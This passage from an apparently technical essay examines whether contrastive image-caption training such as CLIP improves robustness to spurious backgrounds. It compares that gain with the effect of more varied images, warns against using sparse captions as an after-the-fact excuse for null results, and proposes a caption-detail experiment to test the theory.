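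The theorems also don't compare the two causes, because they hold the images' distribution fixed, but the two-feature model can be used to compare them. Suppose $\sigma_{core} = 1$, the background barely varies, and more varied images lower the agreement rate between animal and background from 95% to 75%.

| Classifier | Minority accuracy at 95% agreement | Minority accuracy at 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|
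| Supervised, exact class probability | 32% | 67% |
| Linear contrastive loss, full captions | 71% | 77% |

Even in the model that Xue and colleagues use, more varied images can improve the supervised classifier nearly as much as switching to contrastive training on the old images. They also reduce the contrastive advantage from 39 points to 10.

### Can sparse captions excuse every null result?

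If a contrastive model is no more robust than a supervised one, a defender of the theory can always say the captions were too poor. Offering this explanation only after the result is known makes the theory untestable. The explanation is legitimate only if, before training, someone measures how often the captions describe the object and uses that to predict the size of the contrastive model's advantage.

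Some evidence already goes against the expectation that CLIP's advantage will grow with the dataset. On YFCC-15M, which has 32 times as many photographs as ImageNet-Captions, the classifier built on SimCLR was about as robust as CLIP. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP's lead was largest where the misleading images had only template captions, although the theory with many classes predicts no benefit from such captions. An explanation based on batching, like the one Wen and colleagues found for class frequency, might fit that result better.

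The theory's riskiest prediction concerns what the captions describe. Suppose every caption in one set of photographs is expanded in two versions, one with more detail about the labelled animal and the other with more about its surroundings. Among models with equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, those trained on the first version should do better on animals in unusual places, and those trained on the second should gain nothing. If detailed descriptions of the animals didn't help either, sparse captions could no longer explain the lack of improvement. Results from the coloured-digit experiment matched a version of this prediction using simulated captions, but none of the photograph experiments described here separates the two kinds of detail.
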